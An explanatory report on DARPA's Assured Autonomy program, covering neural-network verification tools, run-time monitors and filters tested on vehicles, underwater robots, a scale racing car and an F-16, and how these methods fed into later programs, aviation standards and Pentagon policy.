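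DARPA wrote that the lidar method satisfied "mathematical correctness properties" and showed "significant performance improvements over a baseline system". It did not name the properties or the baseline, and it gave no error rates, speeds or number of runs. The improvement could be in labeling accuracy, computing time or something else. Without knowing the properties, readers also cannot tell how much was proved. Engineers could plausibly prove that a label stays the same when a measured height changes by a centimeter, but proving that every real obstacle gets the right label would require a formal description of every real obstacle.

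*Autoware in Construction* (2026), a study of off-road driving software, found that even perfect ground segmentation would not be enough to make a route safe, because some ground is unsafe to drive on. The study's lidar system also needed a separate filter for dust.

### Inspecting the seafloor

Northrop Grumman led the undersea evaluation, using technology from Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania. An autonomous vehicle had to inspect seafloor infrastructure along a set path without a prior map of the area. Such a task typically requires detailed instructions and several missions. DARPA reported that the vehicle, using a learned component, completed it in one mission with only basic guidance, and that this significantly reduced the time and energy required.

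Those are mainly claims about efficiency, and DARPA gave no figures for them. It also did not name the vehicle or the test site. It wrote that the teams had integrated their technology into a "demonstration platform", so it is unclear whether the vehicle was in the water.

Vanderbilt's papers are much more detailed, but their underwater results come from simulation. The university received $7.4 million for its part of the program, according to Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*. Much of the work went into the *ALC toolchain*, software for building systems with learned components and organizing the evidence that they are safe. Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components*, used it to develop a controller for a simulated vehicle that follows a pipeline:

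1. **Modeling.** Engineers describe the system's components and the connections between them. The path planner, which chooses the vehicle's heading, has two interchangeable versions, a conventional algorithm and a neural network.
2. **Data collection.** The conventional planner gets the pipeline's exact position from the simulator and steers the vehicle along many different layouts. Each run takes place twice, the second time with random disturbances, so that the data include recoveries from bad positions.
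3. **Training.** The network learns to choose similar headings from camera images, without the exact position.
4. **Evaluation.** The network steers in new simulations. Engineers measure its heading error, the vehicle's distance from the pipeline and whether the pipeline stays in view.
5. **Assurance.** Engineers build an assurance case and link its claims to the test results and other evidence. The full case for this vehicle had about 100 blocks.
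6. **Deployment.** The toolchain configures and launches the software with the chosen version of the planner.

The network chose only the heading. A conventional controller moved the fins and propeller and kept the speed and depth fixed.

The toolchain also stores each trained network with the data and settings that produced it, so an engineer can check which version a proof or test refers to.

The simulated conditions were easy, with a flat seabed, clear water and a pipeline that never changed in size or color. Hartsell and colleagues also acknowledged that the toolchain's formal methods, which estimate reachable sets, are typically not enough to show that a complete system is safe, so the assurance case still needed test results.

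### Faults, monitors and risk underwater

Vanderbilt's later work used a simulated BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle with six thrusters that a person normally controls through a cable. In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (2021), Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues added a monitor for the network that interprets the vehicle's sonar images. The vehicle slows down if the images start to look unfamiliar, and stops updating its estimate of the pipeline's position if they become even more unfamiliar.

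The main experiment concerned damaged thrusters. A network compares the commands sent to the thrusters with their actual speeds, then estimates which thruster is faulty and how badly. If a thruster has lost up to half its power, the vehicle reduces the matching thruster's power to balance it. If the loss is greater, it switches both off.

A conformal monitor accepts or rejects each diagnosis the network makes. The monitor raised recall from 84% for the network alone to 98%, but it rejected 12.5% of the diagnoses. After a rejection, the vehicle continues as if nothing were wrong, so a rejected warning can leave a real fault uncorrected.

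The monitor gives each diagnosis a score:

score = 0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence

Credibility is the p-value of the network's diagnosis, and confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value of any other diagnosis. The monitor accepts scores above −0.1. If the network's diagnosis has a p-value of 0 and another has 0.7, credibility is 0, confidence is 0.3 and the score is −0.09. The monitor therefore accepts the network's diagnosis even though the p-values strongly favor the other one. Stojcsics and colleagues chose the weights by searching for the best results on eight test sequences, and they do not report how often this happens.

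In 60 simulated missions with a damaged thruster, the complete system still reduced the number the vehicle failed to finish from 27 to six. The six failures all involved severe damage to a rear thruster. The system also reduced the average distance from the planned path from 5.75 meters to about 1.7 meters.

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, estimated the risk of a collision while the vehicle was moving. Their method uses a *bow-tie diagram*, which traces how a threat can lead to an accident and which barriers might stop it. The basic calculation is

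accident rate = threat rate × chance that barrier 1 fails × chance that barrier 2 fails

with one factor for each barrier. If obstacles appear twice an hour and the two barriers fail 10% and 20% of the time, the estimate is 0.04 collisions an hour. The failure chances change with the weather, known faults and the output of monitors.

In a simulated BlueROV2 run, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 25% when a thruster lost power, then fell to 15% after the vehicle adjusted its other thrusters. Hartsell and colleagues called the underwater results preliminary and had not yet compared them with actual collisions. When they made that comparison for a simulated car, the estimates rose and fell with the number of collisions but were too high when the estimated rate exceeded one per minute. Multiplying the chances assumes that the barriers fail independently under the known conditions.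 An undetected electrical fault that disabled both the sonar and the thrusters would make the estimate too low.

University of Pennsylvania researchers working on the same challenge problem studied how to check whether the assumptions behind a proof still held. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), a network steers an underwater vehicle with one command every two seconds. The vehicle counts as safe if it will stay 10 to 50 meters from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One assumption is that the vehicle's position and heading are among those for which the proof succeeded. Monitors estimate the confidence in each assumption and combine the results. The study used a more detailed simulator in place of a real vehicle.

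None of these studies reports a test in water. Stojcsics and colleagues left the transfer to a real BlueROV2 for further research. Vanderbilt University describes the project's physical demonstrator as a small mobile robot that moves like an underwater vehicle. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* lists obstacle avoidance and loss of the pipeline as underwater test cases but gives no figures for either.

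### A racing car with verified controllers

The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale racing car. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) had it drive at up to 2.4 meters per second through a hallway with right-angle turns. A neural network set the steering ten times a second based on lidar distances.

To verify the network with Verisig, the team needed a formula for every lidar reading. For a ray that hits a flat wall, the formula is

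reading = distance to the wall / cos(angle between the ray and the shortest line to the wall)

If the car is 0.75 meters from the wall, a ray at 80 degrees gives a reading of 4.32 meters, but if the car turns one degree, the reading becomes 4.79 meters. A little uncertainty about the heading therefore causes a lot of uncertainty about the network's input. Near a corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls, and Verisig has to analyze each possibility separately. Analyzing the network took only about 10% of the verification time.

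The car's scanner has 1,081 rays, far too many for Verisig, so the team trained networks that used 21, 41 or 61 rays. The team checked whether a car starting anywhere in a range 20 centimeters wide would stay at least 0.3 meters from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to complete a turn.

Verisig proved this for seven of the 12 networks with 21 rays, ran out of time on four, and crashed on one. The team had divided the starting range into 100 pieces, and Verisig finished 98 of them for one network with 41 rays. It verified neither of the networks with 61 rays. Each of the seven complete proofs took roughly 42 to 115 hours of processor time, although the team ran many pieces in parallel.

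The team then drove the car ten times with each 21-ray network in two versions of the real hallway. In one, they had covered most of the reflective surfaces. The results, grouped by whether Verisig had completed a proof, were:

| Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| Five unverified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

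Two of the verified networks did especially badly in the unmodified hallway. One crashed in all ten runs and the other in eight.

The crashes happened because laser pulses bounced off shiny surfaces and did not return, so the scanner registered open space where there was a wall. The team tested this explanation by removing five rays near the corner in simulation. The verified network that had crashed in every real run was then safe in only 24% of simulated runs.

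The proofs were still valid, but each shows only that the car will keep its distance if it starts in the chosen range, moves according to the equations and receives the true distance along every ray. The last condition was false in the unmodified hallway, so the proofs did not apply there. Covering the shiny surfaces made the condition nearly true and eliminated most of the crashes.

Ivanov and colleagues concluded that verification was strongly correlated with safe behavior in the covered hallway. But the unverified networks did just as well there, so the figures do not show that a proof made much difference. This isn't surprising, since a network can be safe even if its proof was not finished. The safety standard was also weaker for the real runs than for the proofs. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, even if it came within 0.3 meters of one.

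The training method was a better predictor of crashes. The team used two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and a later refinement called TD3. In the unmodified hallway, the TD3 networks completed 54 of 60 runs without a crash, while the DDPG networks completed only 22 of 60. Difficulty of verification may also have predicted crashes. Verisig verified two DDPG networks only after the team divided the starting range into pieces of 0.2 centimeters instead of 0.5, which suggested that these networks were unusually sensitive to small changes, and they crashed more than any other verified networks.

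After finding the cause, the team tried and failed to train a network that could tolerate missing rays. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) returned to lidar data from the real car and treated the reflections as adversarial noise. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) instead compared controllers by their risk, including the risk that the real car would hit a wall.

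Vanderbilt tried a different safeguard on an F1/10 car. Karsai's *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI* describes software that uses the network's latest command to calculate the set of positions the car could reach next. If that set touches an obstacle, a fallback controller takes over. The software doesn't have to analyze the network, but it still needs the obstacles' locations.

### What the tests say about combat vehicles

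| | MRZR | Undersea vehicle | Racing car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Follow a planned path around obstacles | Inspect seafloor infrastructure without a prior map | Drive through a hallway with right-angle turns |
| Vehicle | Light off-road military vehicle | Unnamed demonstration platform; simulated vehicles in the papers | One-tenth-scale car |
| Proved | Unnamed properties of the lidar component | A safe distance from a pipeline, in a model and under stated assumptions | Seven of 12 networks with 21 rays keep 0.3 meters from the walls |
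| Measured | Deviation from the mathematical model | Fault detection, path error and estimated risk, all in simulation | Crashes in 240 real runs |
| Published from physical tests | A description without figures | A description without figures | Results for every network |

Of the three demonstrations, the MRZR test used the vehicle most like a combat vehicle, though the MRZR is much lighter than an armored vehicle. The test showed that a learned lidar component and a monitor can run on a military vehicle while it avoids obstacles. DARPA's account does not mention darkness, dust, steep slopes, other traffic or high speed.

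None of the published tests included an enemy. Ordinary shiny surfaces caused verified controllers to fail in the hallway tests, and an opponent could place reflective material deliberately. Smoke or sensor damage could also violate the assumptions behind a proof. Safety responses may also be unsuitable for combat. The simulated underwater vehicles could surface when something went wrong, which is sensible during a pipeline inspection but could reveal a military vehicle's position.

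## What reached later programs, standards and acquisition rules

DARPA assessed Assured Autonomy in June 2022, when it announced the successor program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). It credited Assured Autonomy with verification tools that can "comprehensively explore" a system's behavior, monitors that detect unexpected inputs, recovery strategies that avoid the worst outcomes, and a framework for assurance cases. It also said that two problems remained.

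The new tools helped engineers find defects in learned components faster, but the only remedy was still to retrain the network, which might not remove the defect. The Berkeley tests of TaxiNet had shown that retraining can make a network worse.

The other problem was that the fallback could prevent a vehicle from completing its mission. Monitors and recovery maneuvers keep the vehicle safe, but a network that performs poorly in new conditions triggers them often, so the vehicle keeps stopping. The monitor that Păsăreanu and colleagues derived for the taxiing system had the same weakness, because it kept the aircraft safe by aborting.

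DARPA was frank about these limits but generous about the tools. Even in 2026, "comprehensively" was accurate only for small systems with well-defined inputs.

Whether the program achieved transition depends on how the term is defined. It could mean that researchers keep using the tools, later programs build on the methods, standards bodies adopt them, or the Pentagon writes them into its rules for buying weapons. The evidence is strong for continued use in research, thin for standards and weakest for Pentagon rules.

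### ANSR: components that are easier to assure

Assured Autonomy mostly took neural networks as they were and tried to make them safe. ANSR set out to change the components by combining networks with symbolic methods, such as written rules, equations, maps and short programs. Engineers can read a rule, verify it and correct it without retraining. But rules handle raw sensor data badly, and nobody can write enough of them to cover common sense. DARPA's example was Cyc, a knowledge base with tens of millions of rules that is still inadequate for many real tasks.

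DARPA sketched one way to train such a hybrid:

1. Adjust the network's weights to fit the data, as in ordinary training.
2. Search for a combination of known building blocks, such as equations or short programs, that reproduces the same data.
3. Combine the result with the network and measure the fit again.
4. Repeat until the symbolic part stops changing.

Take a car that brakes for obstacles. A hybrid could use a network to estimate the distance and a formula to decide when to brake:

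brake if distance < speed² / (2 × deceleration) + margin

At 20 meters per second, with a deceleration of 5 meters per second squared and a margin of 10 meters, the car brakes when the obstacle is less than 50 meters away. An engineer who finds the margin too small can change that one number. But a neural network still estimates the distance from camera images, so the hardest part of the specification problem remains.

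Early evidence for the approach was encouraging but limited. DARPA cited one study in which a system learned control policies as small programs and avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. In another, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of where objects were and which way they faced. In several cases, accuracy was 30% to 40% above the baseline.

DARPA also argued that the industry could not sustain training ever-larger models because of the data and computing power they need. That forecast now looks wrong, but the narrower point, that military vehicles often have little of either in the field, is still reasonable.

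#### What ANSR kept and changed

ANSR kept Assured Autonomy's assurance case, its interest in formal proofs and the planned length of each phase. DARPA asked the ANSR assurance teams to map an "assured region" in which a system provably meets its specification, and to estimate the risk outside it. This approach is more realistic than expecting one proof to cover a whole mission.

The program also judges systems by whether they complete the mission, which addresses the problem with fallbacks. In the planned demonstration, a soldier chooses only the area of interest, and an autonomous aircraft then surveys that dense urban area. It identifies people and vehicles and what they are doing, and builds a shared map. The aircraft also carries an "effects payload", a military term that can include weapons, and a person supervises its use.

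DARPA planned to start with simulated games and end with live exercises at military sites. The first phase split the mission into three parts. Two of them assumed perfect perception, so they left out the component that caused most of the problems in the taxiing system.

The targets were ambitious:

- Performance should fall by less than 5% when evaluators change the scene, for example by altering how people move.
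- Components and complete systems should improve on current baselines by a factor of ten. DARPA expected conventional methods to recognize objects with 60% accuracy, so for that task the target makes sense only for errors, which would have to fall from 40% to 4%.

ANSR added a separate team to attack the other teams' assurance claims. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as the evaluator. That is an improvement on the aircraft tests in Assured Autonomy, where Boeing led the evaluation of neural networks it had developed.

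The same announcement shows the clearest link between Assured Autonomy and ANSR. Three of the four organizations working on ANSR's assurance methods, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins Aerospace, had worked on Assured Autonomy. The fourth is SRI International.

DARPA told bidders to assume a start date of January 5, 2023, so the last phase would end in early January 2027. It did not announce the teams until September 2023, so the live exercises may come after that 2027 date.

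### SABER: attacking the finished system

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) announced a program with a very different method. SABER is building a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy, to attack military AI systems and measure the damage.

The program plans two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise has four experiments. The first experiment measures what existing attack methods can do, and the other three add new methods.

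The attacks can be physical, such as a printed pattern that confuses a camera. They can also involve breaking into computers, interfering with sensors or making small changes to a network's inputs. The red team has to work through the AI, so it may alter a network's weights to make it steer badly but may not take over the steering directly.

DARPA's main criticism of earlier research was that it made attacks too easy, because attackers usually knew the network's weights and controlled its input exactly. DARPA therefore regarded the published attacks as an upper bound on the danger and wanted to know how much danger remains in the field. SABER's red team gets no passwords or weights in advance, and its printed patterns have to work despite glare, bad weather and changing camera angles.

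A robustness proof wouldn't answer that question, because such proofs typically cover only tiny changes to each pixel, and a printed pattern changes some pixels by a lot. A system that survives SABER's attacks, however, may still fail against one that the red team did not try.

DARPA wrote that "there is no well-developed capability" for testing fielded military AI against such attacks. Assured Autonomy's tools mostly addressed accidents, so this is not a judgment on them. But Neema's original goal in 2017 was to guarantee safety "in adversarial environments", and more than seven years later DARPA was still looking for basic ways to test systems against an adversary.

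| | Assured Autonomy | ANSR | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2017 | June 2022 | March 2025 |
| Aim | Make vehicles with learned components safe | Build learned components that are easier to assure | Find out how an enemy could defeat military AI |
| Main evidence | Proofs, monitors, simulation, vehicle tests | Proofs, risk estimates, mission results | Attacks under realistic conditions |
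| Evaluator | The teams that supplied the testbeds | Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | A government team |

SABER complements the earlier work but does not continue it. According to published accounts, none of the vehicle tests included an enemy, and SABER comes closest to filling that gap.

### The tools after the program

Two of the three best-known verification tools, NNV and Marabou, are still active, with a new version of NNV and a Marabou workshop in 2026. Verisig has had less visible activity since version 2.0 came out in 2021.

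This activity is a success for a research program, because university software is often abandoned when its grant ends, but it falls short of what DARPA wanted. According to Barve's portal, the tools were to become part of the software that companies and the military use to design vehicles. New versions and workshops show that researchers use the tools, but they give little indication of whether engineers in industry do.

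Industrial use is better documented for some related NASA software. Brat's *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance* lists Boeing, the FAA and DARPA among the users of AdvoCATE, the assurance case tool that the program's taxiing teams used. NASA has kept developing it so that engineers can update safety cases while a system operates. General Electric incorporated AdaStress, another NASA tool, into its own test software. AdaStress uses reinforcement learning to search simulations for the most likely path to a failure.

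These achievements are NASA's, not DARPA's, but they suggest that companies will adopt assurance software when it fits the way they already work. An assurance case organizes evidence that an aircraft maker needs anyway, and AdaStress improves testing that the company already does. Using a neural network verifier adds a new task, because engineers must specify a precise mathematical property for the network.

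### Safety filters and the F-16

Run-time assurance has come closer to use on military aircraft than proofs about neural networks have. It doesn't require anyone to understand the network, and a test pilot can try it in flight.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) did preparatory work for one such test in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*. The team, led from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), studied a hypothetical flight called Have Leash, in which a neural network steers a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A run-time assurance system prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside a *geofence*, a boundary on the map that it must not cross.

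The team analyzes hazards by examining every command in the system for ways it could be unsafe. A command can be dangerous if a controller gives it in the wrong situation, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or not long enough. For example, turning away from the lead aircraft too late, or ending the turn too soon, risks a collision. Each case leads to a safety requirement that engineers can build into the design.

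In Have Leash, the assurance system would correct the network, the test aircraft would switch off both if they exceeded a separate set of limits, and a human pilot on board could take over at any time. The flights would be only in daylight and good weather, with a lead aircraft flying a planned path. These precautions suit an experiment, but an operational wingman would not have most of them.

#### From switching to filtering

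Collins's taxiing system intervened by ordering the aircraft to slow down or stop. Hobbs and colleagues planned to use a *filter*, which changes the network's command as little as possible. The filter relies on a function h that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. It chooses the command closest to the network's own that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number. (The actual rule allows more general functions of h.) The closer the aircraft gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach.

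Suppose h is the height above a minimum altitude and α is 0.1 per second. The aircraft may then descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the minimum, but at only 10 feet per second when it is 100 feet above. If the network commands a descent of 50 feet per second, the filter allows it at 1,000 feet and reduces it to 10 feet per second at 100 feet. An aircraft that always stays within this limit never drops below the minimum, because the permitted descent rate shrinks to zero along with the remaining height.

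It is hard to find a function h whose condition the aircraft can always meet. Height alone isn't enough because a real aircraft can't stop descending instantly. The function must also account for speed and the limits of the controls, much as Collins's monitor had to predict where a braking aircraft would stop.

#### Fourteen tests with a human pilot

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes a related system on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force modified to test experimental flight controls. The system gets around the difficulty by simulating an escape. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, and it takes the smallest safety margin along that path as h. It then blends two commands:

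final command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command

λ = e^(−β × h)

The number β sets how early the system begins to intervene. When β × h is 3, the escape command has a weight of only 5%. When β × h is 0.7, the two commands have about equal weight. At the limit, h is 0 and the system has full control.

The team carried out 14 tests in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024, with the pilot trying to break the limits. In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed toward the ceiling and then the floor. In others, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, and the system banked the aircraft until it flew alongside the boundary. The aircraft did not break the altitude limits or cross the geofences, even when the pilot tried to break two limits at once.

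The researchers counted all 14 tests as successes, but the aircraft did not stay exactly within every limit. The force on the pilot was supposed to stay between 0.2 and 4 g, and it went outside that range by fractions of a g. The system enforced this limit only by capping the command, and the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the system.

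These small overshoots occurred because the proof behind the system applies to a simplified aircraft with no wind and a basic model of how the controls respond, just as Verisig's proofs applied to a racing car with perfect lidar. The researchers argue that theory developed for other robots supports the use of simple models, and they suggest a larger safety margin or a better model of the controls as a remedy.

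These tests are good evidence that a filter can restrain an uncooperative pilot in a fast jet, but no neural network flew the aircraft. A network could make mistakes that a pilot would not, such as switching rapidly between extreme commands, and only further tests would show how the filter handles them.

#### Did this come from Assured Autonomy?

The documented connection between the F-16 research and Assured Autonomy is slight. The researchers cite Collins's taxiing system as a successful use of run-time assurance but do not name the program, and an Air Force Office of Scientific Research grant for test and evaluation funded their work. The research is more closely linked to AFRL's own work, as Kerianne Hobbs worked with two of the F-16 researchers on a 2025 simulation study of collision avoidance and geofencing.

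One of Hobbs's co-authors also worked at Galois, which had developed monitors and recovery methods for Assured Autonomy. An exchange of ideas is therefore plausible but not established. The basic idea of run-time assurance dates from the 1990s, and filters of this kind have their own research tradition. DARPA's program helped show that the idea could work with a neural network on a taxiing aircraft, but the F-16 flights would probably have been possible without the program.

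### Aviation standards

Aviation regulators already accept formal proofs for ordinary software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the DO-178C software standard, explains how a manufacturer can replace some tests with a proof. It assumes there are written requirements that the software can be proved to meet, so it is of little use for a neural network that learned its task from examples.

Run-time assurance already had a standard of its own, ASTM F3269, before DARPA's contracts began, so the program can't take credit for its origin.

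A joint committee of SAE International (G-34) and its European counterpart, EUROCAE (WG-114), is responsible for new standards on machine learning in aircraft. Brat names Ganesh Pai as NASA's participant in G-34. Pai had also worked on the program's attempts to calculate how safely TaxiNet was taxiing, so at least one of the program's researchers has worked directly on the committee.

Pai's research for the committee concerned the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as daylight, dry runways and certain speeds. A standard way of describing these conditions is less ambitious than a requirement for proofs, but it would help engineers decide which inputs a proof should cover.

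In 2023, Collins published a joint report with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning. The case study was a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft component will last, the same kind that Collins supplied to the verification competition. The report explores possible methods and does not require manufacturers to use them, but it is a sign that a major regulator takes neural network verification seriously, at least for networks with a few well-understood inputs.

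### Pentagon rules

*DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) is the Pentagon's central policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic testing to provide sufficient confidence in a weapon.

"Verification" here has its broad systems-engineering meaning of any check that a product meets its requirements, including tests, inspections and reviews. The policy statement sets the goal but does not require formal verification, so a contractor could comply without proving anything about a neural network. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* likewise reported that the directive does not set specific testing protocols for AI.

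The directive also applies only to weapons, so it would not cover an unarmed aircraft that taxis by camera or an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines. DARPA's teams did most of their work on these kinds of vehicles.

The Pentagon also published a guidebook in 2025 on testing AI-enabled systems during development. Guidebooks are advisory, so program managers could choose another method even if a guidebook strongly recommended formal verification.

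#### The 2026 changes

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version.

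The memorandum also called for standardized methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating national security AI within 120 days, or by October 3. It does not mention formal verification. The definitions it gives are still useful for judging where the program's methods might fit:

- **Reliability** means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. A closed-loop proof addresses exactly this, as long as the real conditions match the model.
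- **Robustness** includes performance outside the intended operating conditions. A proof that covers a stated set of inputs can't establish this, and no test can cover every surprise either.
- **Controllability** means that people can monitor a system and correct it. Monitors and run-time assurance are the closest match.

Run-time assurance therefore seems more likely than formal verification to benefit from the new policy. But the memorandum also directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, and they could see a proof that takes months as one of those barriers. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned the defense secretary that a rushed update might cut testing and verification short.

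Congress has been considering its own rules. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would put into law requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate panel had approved rules in this area, but neither a bill nor a panel's vote binds the Pentagon.

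#### What the test office's listing means

In May 2022, the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), which oversees realistic trials of major weapons, posted a short description of Assured Autonomy on its website. The description names the project lead and sponsor and repeats DARPA's hope that commercial and defense engineers would use the tools. It contains no test results and no request that weapons programs use the tools. The listing shows that the office knew about the research, but not that it endorsed it.

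Brat reports that researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center gave the Pentagon input on draft guidelines for testing autonomous systems. Brat's slides do not describe that input, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon adopted formal verification or any of DARPA's tools.

### Why proofs have not become a requirement

Immature tools are an obvious explanation. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) credited Assured Autonomy with advancing both formal methods and monitoring, but warned that formal methods are hard to scale because the number of situations a vehicle can encounter grows so quickly. One of the three researchers works at the Army Research Laboratory, so this is partly a view from inside the military.

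The tools' immaturity can't fully explain why the Pentagon doesn't require proofs. Several tools now settle every query on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, most in seconds. The Pentagon could require proofs for small networks like these before tools can handle large camera networks. A rule could also require a proof wherever one is practical and accept other evidence elsewhere.

Missing specifications are a more basic obstacle for perception systems, because faster computers will not supply them. Even where the inputs are simple, as with ACAS Xu, engineers can write the wrong specification. A Pentagon requirement for formal verification would do little good if contractors could choose easy properties to prove, and it might do harm by giving officials false confidence.

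There is also a mismatch between when engineers can produce proofs and when the government tests what it buys. Ellis and colleagues tried to fit the new methods into the normal sequence of designing, buying and maintaining a system, placing formal methods in the design stage and methods that measure a finished system's performance in the acquisition stage. This is partly because tools such as NNV and Marabou need the network itself, with all its weights, while a road test needs only the vehicle. Government testers who receive a sealed product can't run a verifier on it unless the contract includes the network.

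Contracts are therefore important, because a company has little reason to pay for a proof that its customer has not requested. The Pentagon's strictest check on autonomous weapons, a review by senior officials, had created little pressure to produce such proofs by 2019, when a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review, which the directive allows in cases of urgent military need. Weapons have become much more autonomous since then, but the statement shows that a strict policy can exist for years without creating much demand for evidence.

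The directive and the 2026 memorandum are both public, so secrecy can't explain their wording. But secrecy could easily hide the use of a tool, because contractors rarely publish the safety evidence for a weapon and the 2026 memorandum allows the new test methods to be classified. An engineer could have run Marabou on a network in a military aircraft without leaving a public record, so the lack of a public citation would be weak evidence that no acquisition program had used it.

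Missing specifications and weak demand are the most convincing explanation for the limited use of neural network verification tools. The lack of specifications holds back proofs about camera-based systems. The tools are often good enough for smaller networks with clear inputs, but the Pentagon's published policy gives contractors no specific reason to use them.
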